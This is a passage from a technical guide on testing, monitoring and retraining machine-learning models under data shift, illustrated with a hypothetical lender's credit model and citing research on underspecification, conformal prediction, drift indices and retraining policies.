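| 5. Run stress tests | Checks each requirement on every version | A requirement that the chosen version fails |
| 6. Run in parallel | Lets the model score live applications while the existing process decides | Differences that nobody can explain |

Retraining comes before the stress tests so that the lender can see whether a stress-test result depends on the seed.

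The later steps are only as good as the list of requirements. D'Amour and colleagues treat a requirement as a contract, meaning an explicit statement about the model's behaviour that a test can prove false. "The model treats applicants fairly" is too vague to test in this way. The lender could instead require an error rate of at most 15% for applicants with very short credit histories, an accuracy of at least 87% on applications from the comparison website, and the same decision for a salaried applicant whichever bank receives the salary.

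A standard benchmark cannot replace such a list. D'Amour and colleagues compared models with equal held-out scores and often found little correlation between their results on different stress tests, so a model that performs well under one change may perform badly under another.

### Three kinds of stress test

A stratified test compares the model's performance across subgroups. If 5% of applicants have very short credit histories, the lender's 2,000 held-out cases include only 100 such applicants. With an error rate of 15%, the margin of error for this group would be 7 percentage points either way, which is too wide to check the requirement. To reduce the margin to 3 points, the lender needs about 540 such cases, which it may have to collect separately.

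A shifted test measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. The lender could use past loans from another sales channel, or alter its existing records. The alteration has to imitate the right cause. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, using a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. They compared a real drop in customers' activity with a failed database join, which they imitated by setting recorded activity to zero for a random half of customers. In both cases they reweighted old records to estimate the model's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are right.

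When activity had really dropped, the reweighted estimate was off by 0.01. After the simulated join failure, it was off by 0.16, which was worse than assuming nothing had changed (0.09). Reweighting treated customers with missing data as inactive, although many were still active and likely to stay. The lender can therefore use reweighting to test the effect of a new mix of applicants, but to test the effect of a broken data feed, it should blank out the affected field in labelled records and keep the true outcomes.

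A contrastive test uses pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect. The lender could copy 500 applications from salaried people and change only the entry for whether the salary goes into an account at the lender. Model A relies on the job entry, so it returns the same decision for both versions of each application, while Model B relies on the account entry and changes many of its decisions.

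Contrastive tests are easy to run because they do not need outcomes. The two decisions should match whether or not the borrower later repays. D'Amour and colleagues ran such a test on models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. They shifted the recorded time of day and counted how many predictions flipped, including in two models that differed only in their random seed. The altered cases must be plausible. If the lender doubles an applicant's income but leaves the job title and tax payments unchanged, a strange prediction may result from the unrealistic application rather than a fault in the model.

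### How many training runs a conclusion needs

Suppose the lender's ten versions all score about 90% on the held-out test, but between 80% and 89% on applications like those from the website. A developer who had trained only one version could have reported any score in that range. The spread shows that the pipeline leaves performance on these applications to chance. It also suggests that the pipeline can produce a version that meets the 87% requirement. The lender should still test the best version again on new cases, because the highest of ten scores is partly luck.

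To release one particular model, the lender needs enough test cases to measure that model's accuracy, and further training runs don't help with this. If the lender plans to retrain every quarter, each new version is another sample from the training pipeline. As with repeated answers from a language model, ten satisfactory versions in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

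Comparing two pipelines takes more runs than most developers expect. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score between seeds and Δ the true difference between the pipelines' average scores. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each pipeline needs about

n = 2σ² · (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 · (σ/Δ)²

training runs. If σ is 2 percentage points on the website test, the lender needs 16 runs of each pipeline to detect a difference of 2 points, and 63 to detect one point.

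*What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this calculation to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. A developer would need 16 seeds per configuration to support a claimed gain of 5 points, and about 100 to support a gain of 2 points. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs.

With very few runs, even the direction of an effect can be wrong. *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025) compared results from three seeds with results from 100 and found that several apparent patterns disappeared or reversed. In one comparison, the differences for the three seeds were +0.009, −0.011 and +0.025, an average of about +0.008, but the average over 100 seeds was −0.0035.

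A larger test set solves only part of the problem. The error bar that developers usually publish reflects the limited number of test questions and ignores differences between training runs. In the experiments on reasoning in Greek, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as that error bar. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two designs of agent in simulated mazes, separates the sources of variation. If both designs train with the same seeds, the number of pairs needed is

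n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ², with V = σ²(seed) + σ²(seed × map)/m + σ²(noise)/(m · r)

Here δ is the difference to detect, m is the number of test maps and r is the number of attempts on each map. The middle term allows for some seeds doing better on particular maps. More maps and attempts shrink the last two terms but leave the first unchanged. If the seed component has a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a one-point difference requires at least 32 pairs of runs, however much testing is done on each.

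The lender may instead want to show that two pipelines are equally good, for example because one is cheaper. It can test whether the difference between them lies within a set margin, as Cortesi and colleagues did for their forecasting models. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, recommend fixing the margin before the experiment. They re-examined a comparison of two training methods, with two runs each, in which the AUCs had differed by less than 0.006. With a margin of 0.01, such an experiment would show equivalence only about 3% of the time. Even if the methods were identical, an 80% chance of showing equivalence would require 12 runs of each.

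That figure of 12 is very uncertain, because Knopov and Shvai had to estimate the variation from four runs. Its 95% interval is 4 to 3,542 runs per method. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the spread before calculating the number of runs needed. Knopov and Shvai say that nobody should plan fewer than five runs per method, and that it is safer to use a cautious upper estimate of the pilot's variance.

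A credit model may train in minutes, so the lender can train it 63 times. It may be able to fine-tune a language model just five times, which is enough to detect only differences of roughly two standard deviations or more.

### Running the model beside the existing process

In a parallel run, the new model receives every live application and the lender records its answers, but the existing process still makes the decisions. An agent can run the same way if it is allowed to propose actions but not carry them out.

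The lender receives 25,000 applications in three months. If the new model and the existing process reach different decisions on 8% of them, staff have 2,000 cases to examine, and reviewing a random 200 would probably reveal the main reasons. A parallel run also exposes faults that old records cannot contain, such as a monthly income in a field meant for annual income.

Testing a new lending model silently alongside the existing process gives the lender limited information about defaults. Most loans will not have run long enough to show whether they will be repaid, and the lender never learns whether applicants refused by the existing process would have repaid loans that the new model would have approved. However, the silent model makes no decisions, so it cannot affect the outcomes. A hospital that tests a sepsis model this way avoids the problem of alerts that change both the treatment and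 the diagnosis.

Parallel running also helps with the main weakness of stress tests, which is that they find only the faults someone thought to look for. Leest and colleagues note that tests before deployment generally cover a list of failures drawn up at design time. The lender can extend its list by running several equally good models in parallel and studying the cases where they disagree. Models A and B, for example, disagree far more often on website applicants than on past borrowers. The lender would notice this within days, before making any loans through the website, even if nobody had thought about where salaries go.

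Disagreement between versions of a model cannot reveal a fault that they all share, such as a reliance on surgical ink in skin cancer models. To catch such faults, the lender depends on staff who know the business and on adding a new test after every incident.

After the parallel run, the lender can let the model decide a small random share of applications. Software engineers call this a canary release, or an A/B test if its purpose is to compare two versions. A small share limits the losses if the model is bad, but it also provides less data for judging the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the default rate from 5% to 6%, the lender would need about 8,200 loans approved by each process. Even if 5,000 loans a month were split equally, that would take more than three months, plus the time until borrowers default.

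### Regularisation and averaging

If a model fails a test, the lender can change how it trains. Regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss, most simply on the squares of the weights wⱼ:

minimise (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ · Σ wⱼ²

A larger λ makes it more costly for the model to fit coincidences, which reduces over-fitting. Developers usually choose λ on the validation set.

The penalty also makes the trained model depend less on the random seed. The lender's job entry and account entry nearly always agree, so weights of 1 and 0 on them fit the records about as well as 0 and 1, or ½ and ½. The equal split has a penalty of ½ instead of 1, so training ends close to it whatever the seed. An applicant with a salaried job and an account elsewhere then gets half the credit for having a salary. The versions now agree, but the half credit comes from the penalty, and the lender has no evidence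 that it is right.

Another approach is to train M models with different seeds and average their predictions. If the errors of the individual models have variance s² and any two have correlation ρ, the error of the average has variance

s² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

With a correlation of 0.6 between models, averaging ten of them reduces the variance by 36%, and adding more cannot raise the reduction above 40%. Averaging also makes decisions more stable, because two separate groups of ten models disagree less often than two single models.

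D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging models may do worse on stress tests than carefully choosing one. If eight of the ten models rely on the account entry, the average mostly follows them, and the lender would do better on the website with one of the other two.

Averaging can also hide a disagreement that the lender should know about. One applicant may get a default probability of 10% from all ten models. Another may get 2% from five of them and 18% from the rest. Both have an average of 10%, but for the second applicant the models have not settled anything. The lender can keep this information by recording the lowest and highest prediction from the set of equally good models:

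V(x) = [min f(x), max f(x)], over all f in S(ε)

If the cut-off lies inside this range, the choice of model determines the decision. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) offer a free tool that calculates the range, along with ambiguity and discrepancy, for packages that build models automatically. They compared two such packages, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. H2O returned smaller sets of near-best models, but the models within each set differed more in their predictions and in which inputs mattered.

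This allows a form of abuse that Woźnica and colleagues call x-hacking. A lender could search the set for a model whose explanation will please a regulator, then present that model as the natural result of its pipeline. If the lender records its selection rule before seeing any explanations, a reviewer can later check whether the lender followed it.

### Training deliberately different models

Ten models trained with different random seeds may all rely on the same shortcut. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train several models at once and penalise them for reacting to the same features. For each training case, they calculate the direction in which a small input change would most affect each model's output. The penalty for two models is the squared cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are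 perpendicular. A further constraint keeps the models sensitive to realistic changes rather than to isolated pixels.

They first tested this on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In the training data, each picture was enough to predict the label. Models trained in the ordinary way relied almost entirely on the handwritten digit. Their accuracy was nearly perfect when the digit predicted the label and close to chance when only another picture did, averaging 62.5% over the four conditions. With eight deliberately different models and some further training, the best model for each condition averaged 84.8%. Models trained directly on the test conditions reached 85.5%. Averaging the different models failed completely.

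On the breast tissue images, the method raised accuracy at new hospitals from 68.4% to 82.5%. Both this result and the one for collages depend on being able to pick the best model using labelled examples from the new conditions. The models that did best at one set of new hospitals were typically not the best at another. However, testing the models on fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals ranked them almost exactly as the full test did. A competing method reached 86.7%, so deliberate variety is not the only way to improve accuracy.

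Under this approach, the lender would deliberately produce models like A and B, then have to choose between them. A modest number of loans could be enough to show which is better. Suppose the two models disagree on 30% of website applicants, and A is right in 70% of these cases. The lender would then need about 47 disagreements, or some 160 loans with known outcomes, for an 80% chance of showing that A is better. Some of these loans would have to go to people one of the models would refuse.

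### Imposing what the lender already knows

The lender may know facts about borrowers that its records do not establish. For example, it may be confident that a higher income, with everything else equal, never makes default more likely. A model satisfies this monotonicity constraint if

f(x′) ≤ f(x) whenever x′ differs from x only in having a higher income

In a linear model, developers can enforce the constraint by forbidding a positive weight on income. In a model built from decision trees, they can reject any branch that would break it. The constraint prevents absurd results in parts of the data with few records, where three unlucky borrowers with high incomes could otherwise make high earners look risky.

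If the problem is underspecification, constraining the model may not lower its held-out score. In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time stamps from the data for their kidney injury model, and the model predicted just as well on the held-out test. But removing the surgical ink from the skin cancer photographs would lower that model's score.

A constraint helps only with the fault it addresses. Models A and B can both satisfy the income rule and still disagree about website applicants. To exclude model B, the lender would have to remove the account entry or require it to have no effect. A false constraint does harm. For example, a rule that more debt never lowers the risk could be wrong for people with mortgages, who may default less often on small loans because a bank has already examined their finances.

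### Has special training for robustness worked?

Researchers have designed many training methods to withstand data shift. One well-known method, group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of the worst-served group instead of the average:

minimise over f: max R_g(f), over all groups g

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight methods designed to help models handle new data sources. The researchers used seven image datasets, each combining several sources, such as photographs and sketches, and tested each model on a source left out of its training. After training 45,900 networks, they concluded that carefully tuned ordinary training performed as well as the best of the specialised methods. On one dataset, its average accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 65.5% for the best published result. Much of the earlier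 progress had apparently come from comparing new methods with weak baselines.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also point out that every method has settings, which no organisation can tune on conditions that have not yet occurred. They therefore consider a method incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings. For example, if the lender operates in four regions, it can train on three and test on the fourth, repeat this with each region held out in turn, and choose the settings with the best average result. This rule assumes that the next region will differ from the four in much the same way as they differ from one another.

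Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, report that specialised methods still often fail to beat ordinary training consistently. They attribute this to theories that assume either many varied sources of data or knowledge of the new setting. With few sources, methods that strengthen one condition for success can violate an essential one.

A newer result is more encouraging for organisations with tables of customer records. Tabular foundation models learn from many tables in advance and predict new cases by comparing them with labelled examples. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) used simulated data with two large groups, each making up 45% of the training cases, and two small groups with 5% each. On a test with groups of equal size, an unadapted model had a mean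 accuracy of about 66%, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 31%. For cases from the small groups, the model typically placed 23% of its weight on examples from the same group.

Kim and colleagues retrained 0.016% of the model's parameters to improve results for the worst-served group. The method finds groups by clustering similar cases, so an organisation does not need to label them. For cases from small groups, the typical weight on examples from the same group rose to 56%. Averaged across five real benchmarks, accuracy for the worst group was substantially higher than with the unadapted model or rival methods that also worked without group labels.

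The method addresses only shifts in which familiar groups appear in new proportions. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that pre-training alone does not provide robustness. All nine pre-trained models it tested on three TableShift datasets lost accuracy under the new conditions. Models pre-trained on real tables scored higher than those pre-trained on artificial ones, but their accuracy fell by similar amounts. The lender has good reason to try robust training if it expects more applicants from a small group it already serves. It should compare the result with a well-tuned ordinary model before adopting the more complex method.

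### Making equally good models agree

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, try to settle disagreements by checking which model is right. Their method, pairwise reconciliation, starts with the two models that disagree most on the validation data. It collects the cases on which one model's probability is clearly higher than the other's and compares both with the actual outcomes. The model with the larger error on those cases gets a correction:

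z = λ · (average outcome − the model's average) + (1 − λ) · (average of all models − the model's average)

Here λ sets how much the outcomes count relative to the consensus. Suppose models A and B give a group of applicants average default probabilities of 20% and 10%. The consensus, which is the average of all models, is 15%, and 18% of the group defaulted. Model B is further from the actual rate, at 8 points below it and 5 points below the consensus. With λ = ½, its correction is ½ · 8 + ½ · 5 = 6.5 points, so its average rises to 16.5%. The procedure keeps a correction only if it reduces the model's error, then moves on to other pairs. It applies the same correction to new cases where the two models disagree in the same direction.

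In experiments with 25 models on each of four datasets, including ones on income and reoffending, reconciliation cut the rate of disagreement by between 91% and more than 99%. Two models counted as disagreeing if their probabilities differed by more than 5 percentage points. Accuracy ranged from 0.7% lower to 2.6% higher than with simple averaging. Voting and averaging produce a single answer but do not reduce disagreement between the underlying models.

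Reconciliation does not correct an error that all the models share, so Haghighat and colleagues combine it with local patching, which shifts a model's prediction if the model was mostly too high or too low for similar validation cases. They also test outlier correction, which changes recorded outcomes that the models confidently contradict. Outlier correction seems dangerous for the lender because, if all its models underrate freelancers, the procedure could treat freelancers who repaid as data errors and relabel them as defaults.

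The experiments split each dataset at random, so they did not test reconciliation under data shift. The lender's validation data would contain perhaps 20 relevant cases for website applicants. Reconciliation would then either skip the disagreement for lack of evidence or settle it using a handful of loans.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

If the lender cannot settle a disagreement, it can let the model abstain, so that a loan officer decides. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, use several equally good models to choose the cases. For each case x, they calculate

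c(x) = |f̄(x) − ½| − average of |fₖ(x) − fₖ(v)|

Here f̄ is the average of the models, and v is a slightly altered copy of the case. The average on the right is over all models fₖ and all copies. A case goes to a person if its score is below a threshold. Suppose the lender's models give a payslip an average probability of 58% of being forged, and small alterations move their answers by 3 points. The payslip's score is 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05. A second payslip, with an average of 95% and movements of 2 points, scores 0.43. With a threshold of 0.2, only the first goes to a loan officer.

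Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on language models that judge whether two sentences mean the same. With one model, about 40% of the wrong answers went unreviewed. The share fell to 25% with three models and about 15% with 100, although most of the improvement came with the first ten. The test set had 408 sentence pairs and roughly 70 errors, so the shares could differ considerably on other data. The errors that still went unreviewed include cases where the models agreed on the wrong answer.

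Reviewing cases can take a lot of staff time. Banerjee and colleagues allow the share of reviewed cases to exceed the error rate by up to 15 percentage points. For the lender, with an error rate of 10%, this could mean reviewing 25,000 applications a year, which would take more than 8,000 hours at 20 minutes each. The method also relies on the reviewer getting the answer right. That is reasonable for a forged payslip, which staff can check with the employer, but a loan officer cannot look up whether an applicant will default.

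If the probabilities are well calibrated, the lender can use its costs to calculate the threshold for checking a payslip. If a missed forgery costs $6,000 and a reliable check costs $120, it pays to check every payslip whose probability of being forged exceeds 120/6,000, or 2%.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. Instead of a single answer, it returns a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, called the coverage. For 95% coverage, the lender would proceed as follows:

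1. It takes 999 past loans that played no part in training.
2. For each loan, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. A high score means that the outcome was a surprise.
3. It sorts the scores and notes the 950th smallest, q. In general this is number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, for n loans and an allowed failure rate α.
4. For a new applicant, it returns every outcome whose score would be at most q.

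If q is 0.7, the set includes every outcome with a probability of at least 30%. An applicant with a default probability of 5% gets the set "repays", and the model can decide. An applicant with a default probability of 40% gets both outcomes, and the case goes to a loan officer. The guarantee is

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α

where C(Xₙ₊₁) is the set for the new applicant and Yₙ₊₁ the true outcome. The proof is short. If the new applicant comes from the same source as the 999 past ones, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It is therefore among the lowest 950 with a probability of at least 95%.

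This 95% is again only an average over all applicants, and it does not mean that 95% of the model's own decisions are right. A set with both outcomes always contains the correct one, so all the failures fall on applicants whose set has a single outcome. If 20% of applicants get both outcomes and the overall failure rate is 5%, the failure rate among the other 80% is 6.25%.

Data shift breaks the guarantee because the new score is then no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Suppose the sets fail for 30% of salaried applicants who bank elsewhere and for 4.75% of everyone else. When the first group makes up 1% of applicants, the overall failure rate is 5%, as promised. On the comparison website, where it makes up 30%, the rate is

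0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 4.75% ≈ 12.3%

Coverage has fallen from 95% to less than 88%, although the lender followed every step correctly. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that weighting the past cases can restore the guarantee when only the mix of inputs has changed and the weights are known exactly. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the lender needs new outcomes to reset q.

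Abstention can also fail where the lender most needs it, on applications unlike any in the training records. A neural network may give such an application a default probability of 1%. Conformal prediction would then return the single outcome "repays", and no loan officer would see the case. A separate check that compares each application with the training records can send unusual ones to a loan officer regardless of the model's confidence.

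## Monitoring a model in use and finding the cause of a failure

Tests before release cover only the conditions that the lender could foresee or reproduce. After release, the lender has to use data from real applications to find the remaining faults, and the most useful data, the records of who defaulted, arrive last.

### What the lender can watch, and when

| What the lender watches | When it is available | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
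|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as income | At once | Missing fields, a new mix of applicants | Whether the predictions are wrong |
| Outputs, such as the share of approvals | At once | A sudden change in decisions | Changes that cancel out |
| Early outcomes, such as a missed first payment | After one to three months | Loans that go wrong quickly | Borrowers who get into difficulty later |
| Defaults | After about a year | The actual error on approved loans | Refused applicants, and anything that changed since |

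As du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, default usually means three missed payments in a 12-month cycle, so a bank can compare predicted and actual defaults only when the cycle is complete. Suppose the default rate among a lender's new borrowers rises from 5% to 6%. The lender would need the outcomes of about 3,900 loans to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. It approves that many in less than a month, but it has to wait a year for the outcomes and approves another 60,000 loans while it waits.

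*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes checks on inputs, which reflect current data, from measures of accuracy, which lag by this label delay, the time until the true outcome is known. A chart of the lender's "current" accuracy therefore describes loans it approved a year ago. Using missed first payments as an early sign of default shortens the delay, but only works if they still predict later default as well as they used to.

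### Measuring a change in the inputs

The most widely used measure of a change in inputs, at least in credit scoring, is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of cases in group j in the training data and Pⱼ is the share in use. Suppose half of past borrowers rented their homes, and 70% of current applicants do. The index is then

(0.7 − 0.5) · ln(0.7 / 0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) · ln(0.3 / 0.5) ≈ 0.07 + 0.10 = 0.17

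By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and a value above 0.25 means a substantial one. The lender would note the increase in renters but would not rebuild its model yet.

The rule ignores the number of cases. If the lender divides incomes into ten equal groups and looks at only 100 applicants, the index averages about 0.09 even when nothing has changed, and it exceeds 0.1 by chance about a third of the time. With large samples, a formal statistical test can detect differences that hardly any lender would care about. When du Pisanie and colleagues compared two samples of 100,000 clients, one with 50% men and the other with 50.5%, the test firmly rejected the hypothesis that nothing had changed. The index for the same data is 0.0001.

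The index also becomes infinite if a category appears in only one of the two samples, as would happen when the lender adds a new sales channel. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest the overlap as an alternative that is easier to explain. It is calculated by taking the smaller of the two shares in each group and adding these up. In the renters example, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.3, or 80%.

Checking one input at a time can miss a change in how inputs combine. Suppose half of past borrowers rented, half were under 35, and nearly all the renters were under 35. If the next applicants are again half renters and half under 35, but most of the renters are now 35 or older, the index is zero for both inputs. Monitoring only the model's average output can also miss changes, because one may raise the predicted risk while another lowers it.

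### Alarms without harm, and harm without alarms

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) notes that organisations often use a change in the data as a substitute for a fall in accuracy because the true outcomes are missing. It is a poor substitute because the same change in the data can raise the error, lower it or leave it the same. If the lender's model is wrong for 10% of renters and 10% of owners, a rise in the share of renters from 50% to 70% leaves its error at 10%. If the model is wrong for 15% of renters and 5% of owners, the same rise increases its error from 10% to 12%. With the two rates reversed, the error falls to 8%. The index is 0.17 in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish between them.

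*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) examined a public dataset of 590,000 card transactions. Between the first and second half of the data, 190 of the 428 inputs changed by more than chance could readily explain, yet models showed no consistent loss of performance. An organisation with an alarm on every input would have had 190 alarms to investigate.

An alarm also does not show whether the people or the measurement changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a scorecard that treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everybody's credit record for an advertising campaign, every applicant gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although their finances have not changed.

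The opposite failure is more dangerous. Borrowers can default more often while every index of the inputs stays near zero, as in the earlier example of rising living costs. A lender can partly make up for this by monitoring factors outside its model's inputs, such as inflation and unemployment.

### Estimating accuracy before the outcomes arrive

Several methods estimate a model's accuracy in use without any new outcomes. Each needs something to have stayed the same:

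| Method | Estimate of accuracy | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Accuracy on old cases, weighted to match the new inputs | The relation between inputs and outcomes |
| Average confidence | Average stated probability of the model's answers | Calibration |
| Confidence threshold | Share of new cases above a confidence level chosen on old cases | The link between confidence and being right |
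| Optimal transport | How little the model's probabilities must move to match an expected mix of outcomes | That mix of outcomes |

Suppose the lender's payslip checker processes 1,000 payslips. It is 95% confident in its answer for 600 of them and 75% confident for the other 400, so its estimated accuracy is 87%. If forgers have learned a new technique and the checker is now right on only 60% of those 400, its true accuracy is 81%. The estimate stays at 87% because the checker's confidence has not changed.

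More elaborate methods still have this weakness in a different form. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares average confidence with an optimal-transport method that uses the mix of outcomes in the training data as its reference. The optimal-transport estimates held up better as the mix of the detector's answers shifted, and most were within 0.1 of the true error rate. That may be accurate enough to notice that a radar has stopped working, but a lender could not use it to tell an error rate of 10% from one of 20%.

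*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) offers a better way to estimate new outcome frequencies, but it assumes that cases with a given outcome look the same as before. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) deals with image classifiers and requires the list of possible answers to stay the same, so it would not cover a disease absent from the training data.

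Saurabh Garg and colleagues showed in 2022 that no algorithm can determine a model's accuracy from unlabelled data without assuming something about the shift. Leest and colleagues' music-streaming experiment showed how far reweighting can go wrong after a data fault. They add that researchers have mostly made strong assumptions about where a change originates. In practice, an organisation's mix of customers can change in the same week that a data feed breaks.

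Where staff can find out the truth quickly, checking a random sample is better than any of these estimates. If they check 500 randomly chosen payslips with the employers, the lender knows the accuracy to within about 3.4 percentage points and needs no assumption about the forgers. The lender cannot check loan outcomes this quickly.

### Dividing the error among its causes

When outcomes arrive and the error is higher than expected, the lender needs to know why, because the causes have different remedies. The calculation below is bookkeeping, not a published result. It splits the difference between the error in use and the training error into three parts:

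(test error − training error) + (average error in use − test error) + (this model's error in use − average error in use)

The parts add up to the total by definition. To fill them in, the lender can proceed as follows:

1. It confirms that the live system runs the version that passed the tests and that every field arrives in the right unit. If saved applications get different answers from the live system and the test system, the fault is in the software.
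2. It measures the model's error on its training data and on fresh test data from the same source.
3. It retrains the pipeline on the original data with ten different seeds and scores each new model on the same test data.
4. It scores all the models on recent cases with known outcomes, and subtracts.

Suppose the results are these:

| Measurement | Error | Increase, in points | Part |
|---|---|---|---|
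| Training data | 4% | – | – |
| Fresh test data, every model | 7% | 3 | Over-fitting |
| In use, average of the retrained models | 12% | 5 | Shift |
| In use, this model | 16% | 4 | Peculiar to this model |

The lender can recover about 4 points quickly, without new data, by replacing the model with a typical one from the retrained set. The 5 points affect the whole set, so reducing them requires new data, a repaired feed or different inputs. Regularisation or more training data can reduce the remaining 3 points, but a lender that budgeted for the test error of 7% will have expected these and has only the other 9 to explain.

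The labels on the parts are approximate. The shift part also includes the effect of leakage, because a leaked input helps every model on the test data and none of them in use. It includes the effect of any shortcut that all the models share, such as the surgical ink, for the same reason. The lender can separate some of the causes within the shift part by reweighting its old test cases to match the new applicants. If the error then rises from 7% to 10%, the new mix of inputs accounts for about 3 of the 5 points, and the rest suggests a changed relation between inputs and outcomes or a fault in the data.

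The third part covers only what a new seed changes, so it would miss an arbitrary data-cleaning choice shared by all ten models. Sample size also limits precision, since an error rate of 16% measured on 500 recent cases has a margin of about 3.2 points either way.

A large neural network may have zero training error, which makes the first part look alarming for no reason. Starting from the test score that the organisation based its decision on is more useful, because the first part then measures how much that score was inflated.

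If the retrained models have different test errors, the lender should use this model's own test error in the first part and the average test error in the second. It then reduces the third part by the amount by which this model's test error exceeds the average, to avoid counting that amount twice.

The lender cannot retrain a rented language model ten times, but it can keep several hundred requests with known correct answers and send them every week. If the answers get clearly worse, something has changed on the vendor's side, because the requests are the same. If the answers stay good while complaints increase, the lender should look at what its customers are now asking.

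### Alert, retrain, roll back or switch to a fallback

| Response | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Alert staff and keep the model | The cause is unclear or outcomes are missing | The errors continue during the investigation |
| Retrain | The relation has changed and enough new outcomes exist | The new model learns from bad data |
| Roll back to the previous version | A recent update made things worse | The previous version may be out of date |
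| Switch to a fallback, such as loan officers | No version can be trusted | Higher costs and fewer decisions |

Most research on the subject concerns the timing of retraining. Dasari ran 3,933 simulations in which a simple linear model made predictions on a stream of cases and could be retrained only 5, 10 or 20 times. The data were artificial cases, records of network intrusions, and loans that the American platform LendingClub had made between 2007 and 2018. One policy retrained on a fixed schedule. Another retrained when the recent error rate passed a limit, and a third when a detector found that the error rates in older and newer cases differed by more than chance would allow. The table gives the accuracy after the change for models that stayed frozen between retrainings:

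| Retraining policy | Artificial data | Network intrusions | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a schedule | 65.8% | 84.4% | 70.4% |
| Error above a limit | 61.1% | 75.8% | 66.7% |
| Detector reports a change | 58.1% | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Never | 50.5% | 28.7% | 48.9% |

The schedule, the simplest policy, performed best because the others made poor use of their limited retrainings. The error limit reacted to noise and used 66% to 77% of its retrainings before anything had changed. The detector mostly missed gradual changes. On the artificial data, the policies that react to errors did better than the schedule only when conditions switched back and forth, and that advantage could have been due to chance.

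Scheduled retraining can be missed if the interval is shorter than the time needed to train and install a model. For example, if a new model takes 520 steps to train and install, and the schedule calls for one every 500 steps, every second retraining is skipped.

These results probably overstate the benefit of retraining. Dasari added artificial changes to the real data, so the figure of 48.9% does not show that an old credit model is no better than chance. The simulations also revealed each outcome immediately, whereas a lender waits a year. Dasari expects such delays to hurt the reactive policies most.

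Sadeghian and colleagues did include a delay, of 800 cases, and tested a policy that combines three of the four responses. It retrains only if a detector reports a change, at least 70% of the outcomes in the training window are known, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Otherwise it alerts staff. A new model first handles a fifth of the cases and then all of them, with the old model ready to return. The score of a policy is

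correct predictions − ρ · (retrainings + 0.05 · alerts + 0.2 · rollbacks)

where ρ is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of one wrong prediction. They compared the policy with six others on 13 streams of data, eight of them real.

The combined policy did not always score best, though they had expected it to. When a retraining cost no more than one wrong prediction, a policy that simply retrained, either on a schedule or at each alarm, scored best on every stream. At higher retraining costs, there were four streams on which the combined policy beat both of these and a policy of never retraining, each within a limited range of ρ. The widest of these ranges ran from 162 to 1,984, and the lowest began at 41.

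An organisation can roughly estimate its own ρ, the cost of a retraining divided by the cost of an error. If retraining costs the lender $30,000, including staff time, and a bad loan costs $6,000, then ρ is 5 and frequent retraining looks sensible. If its errors are mostly wrong refusals that cost $500 each, ρ is 60 and the answer is less clear. For a website that loses one cent on a poor recommendation and pays $100 for a retraining, ρ is 10,000. At that ratio, never retraining would have beaten the combined policy on at least ten of the 13 streams.

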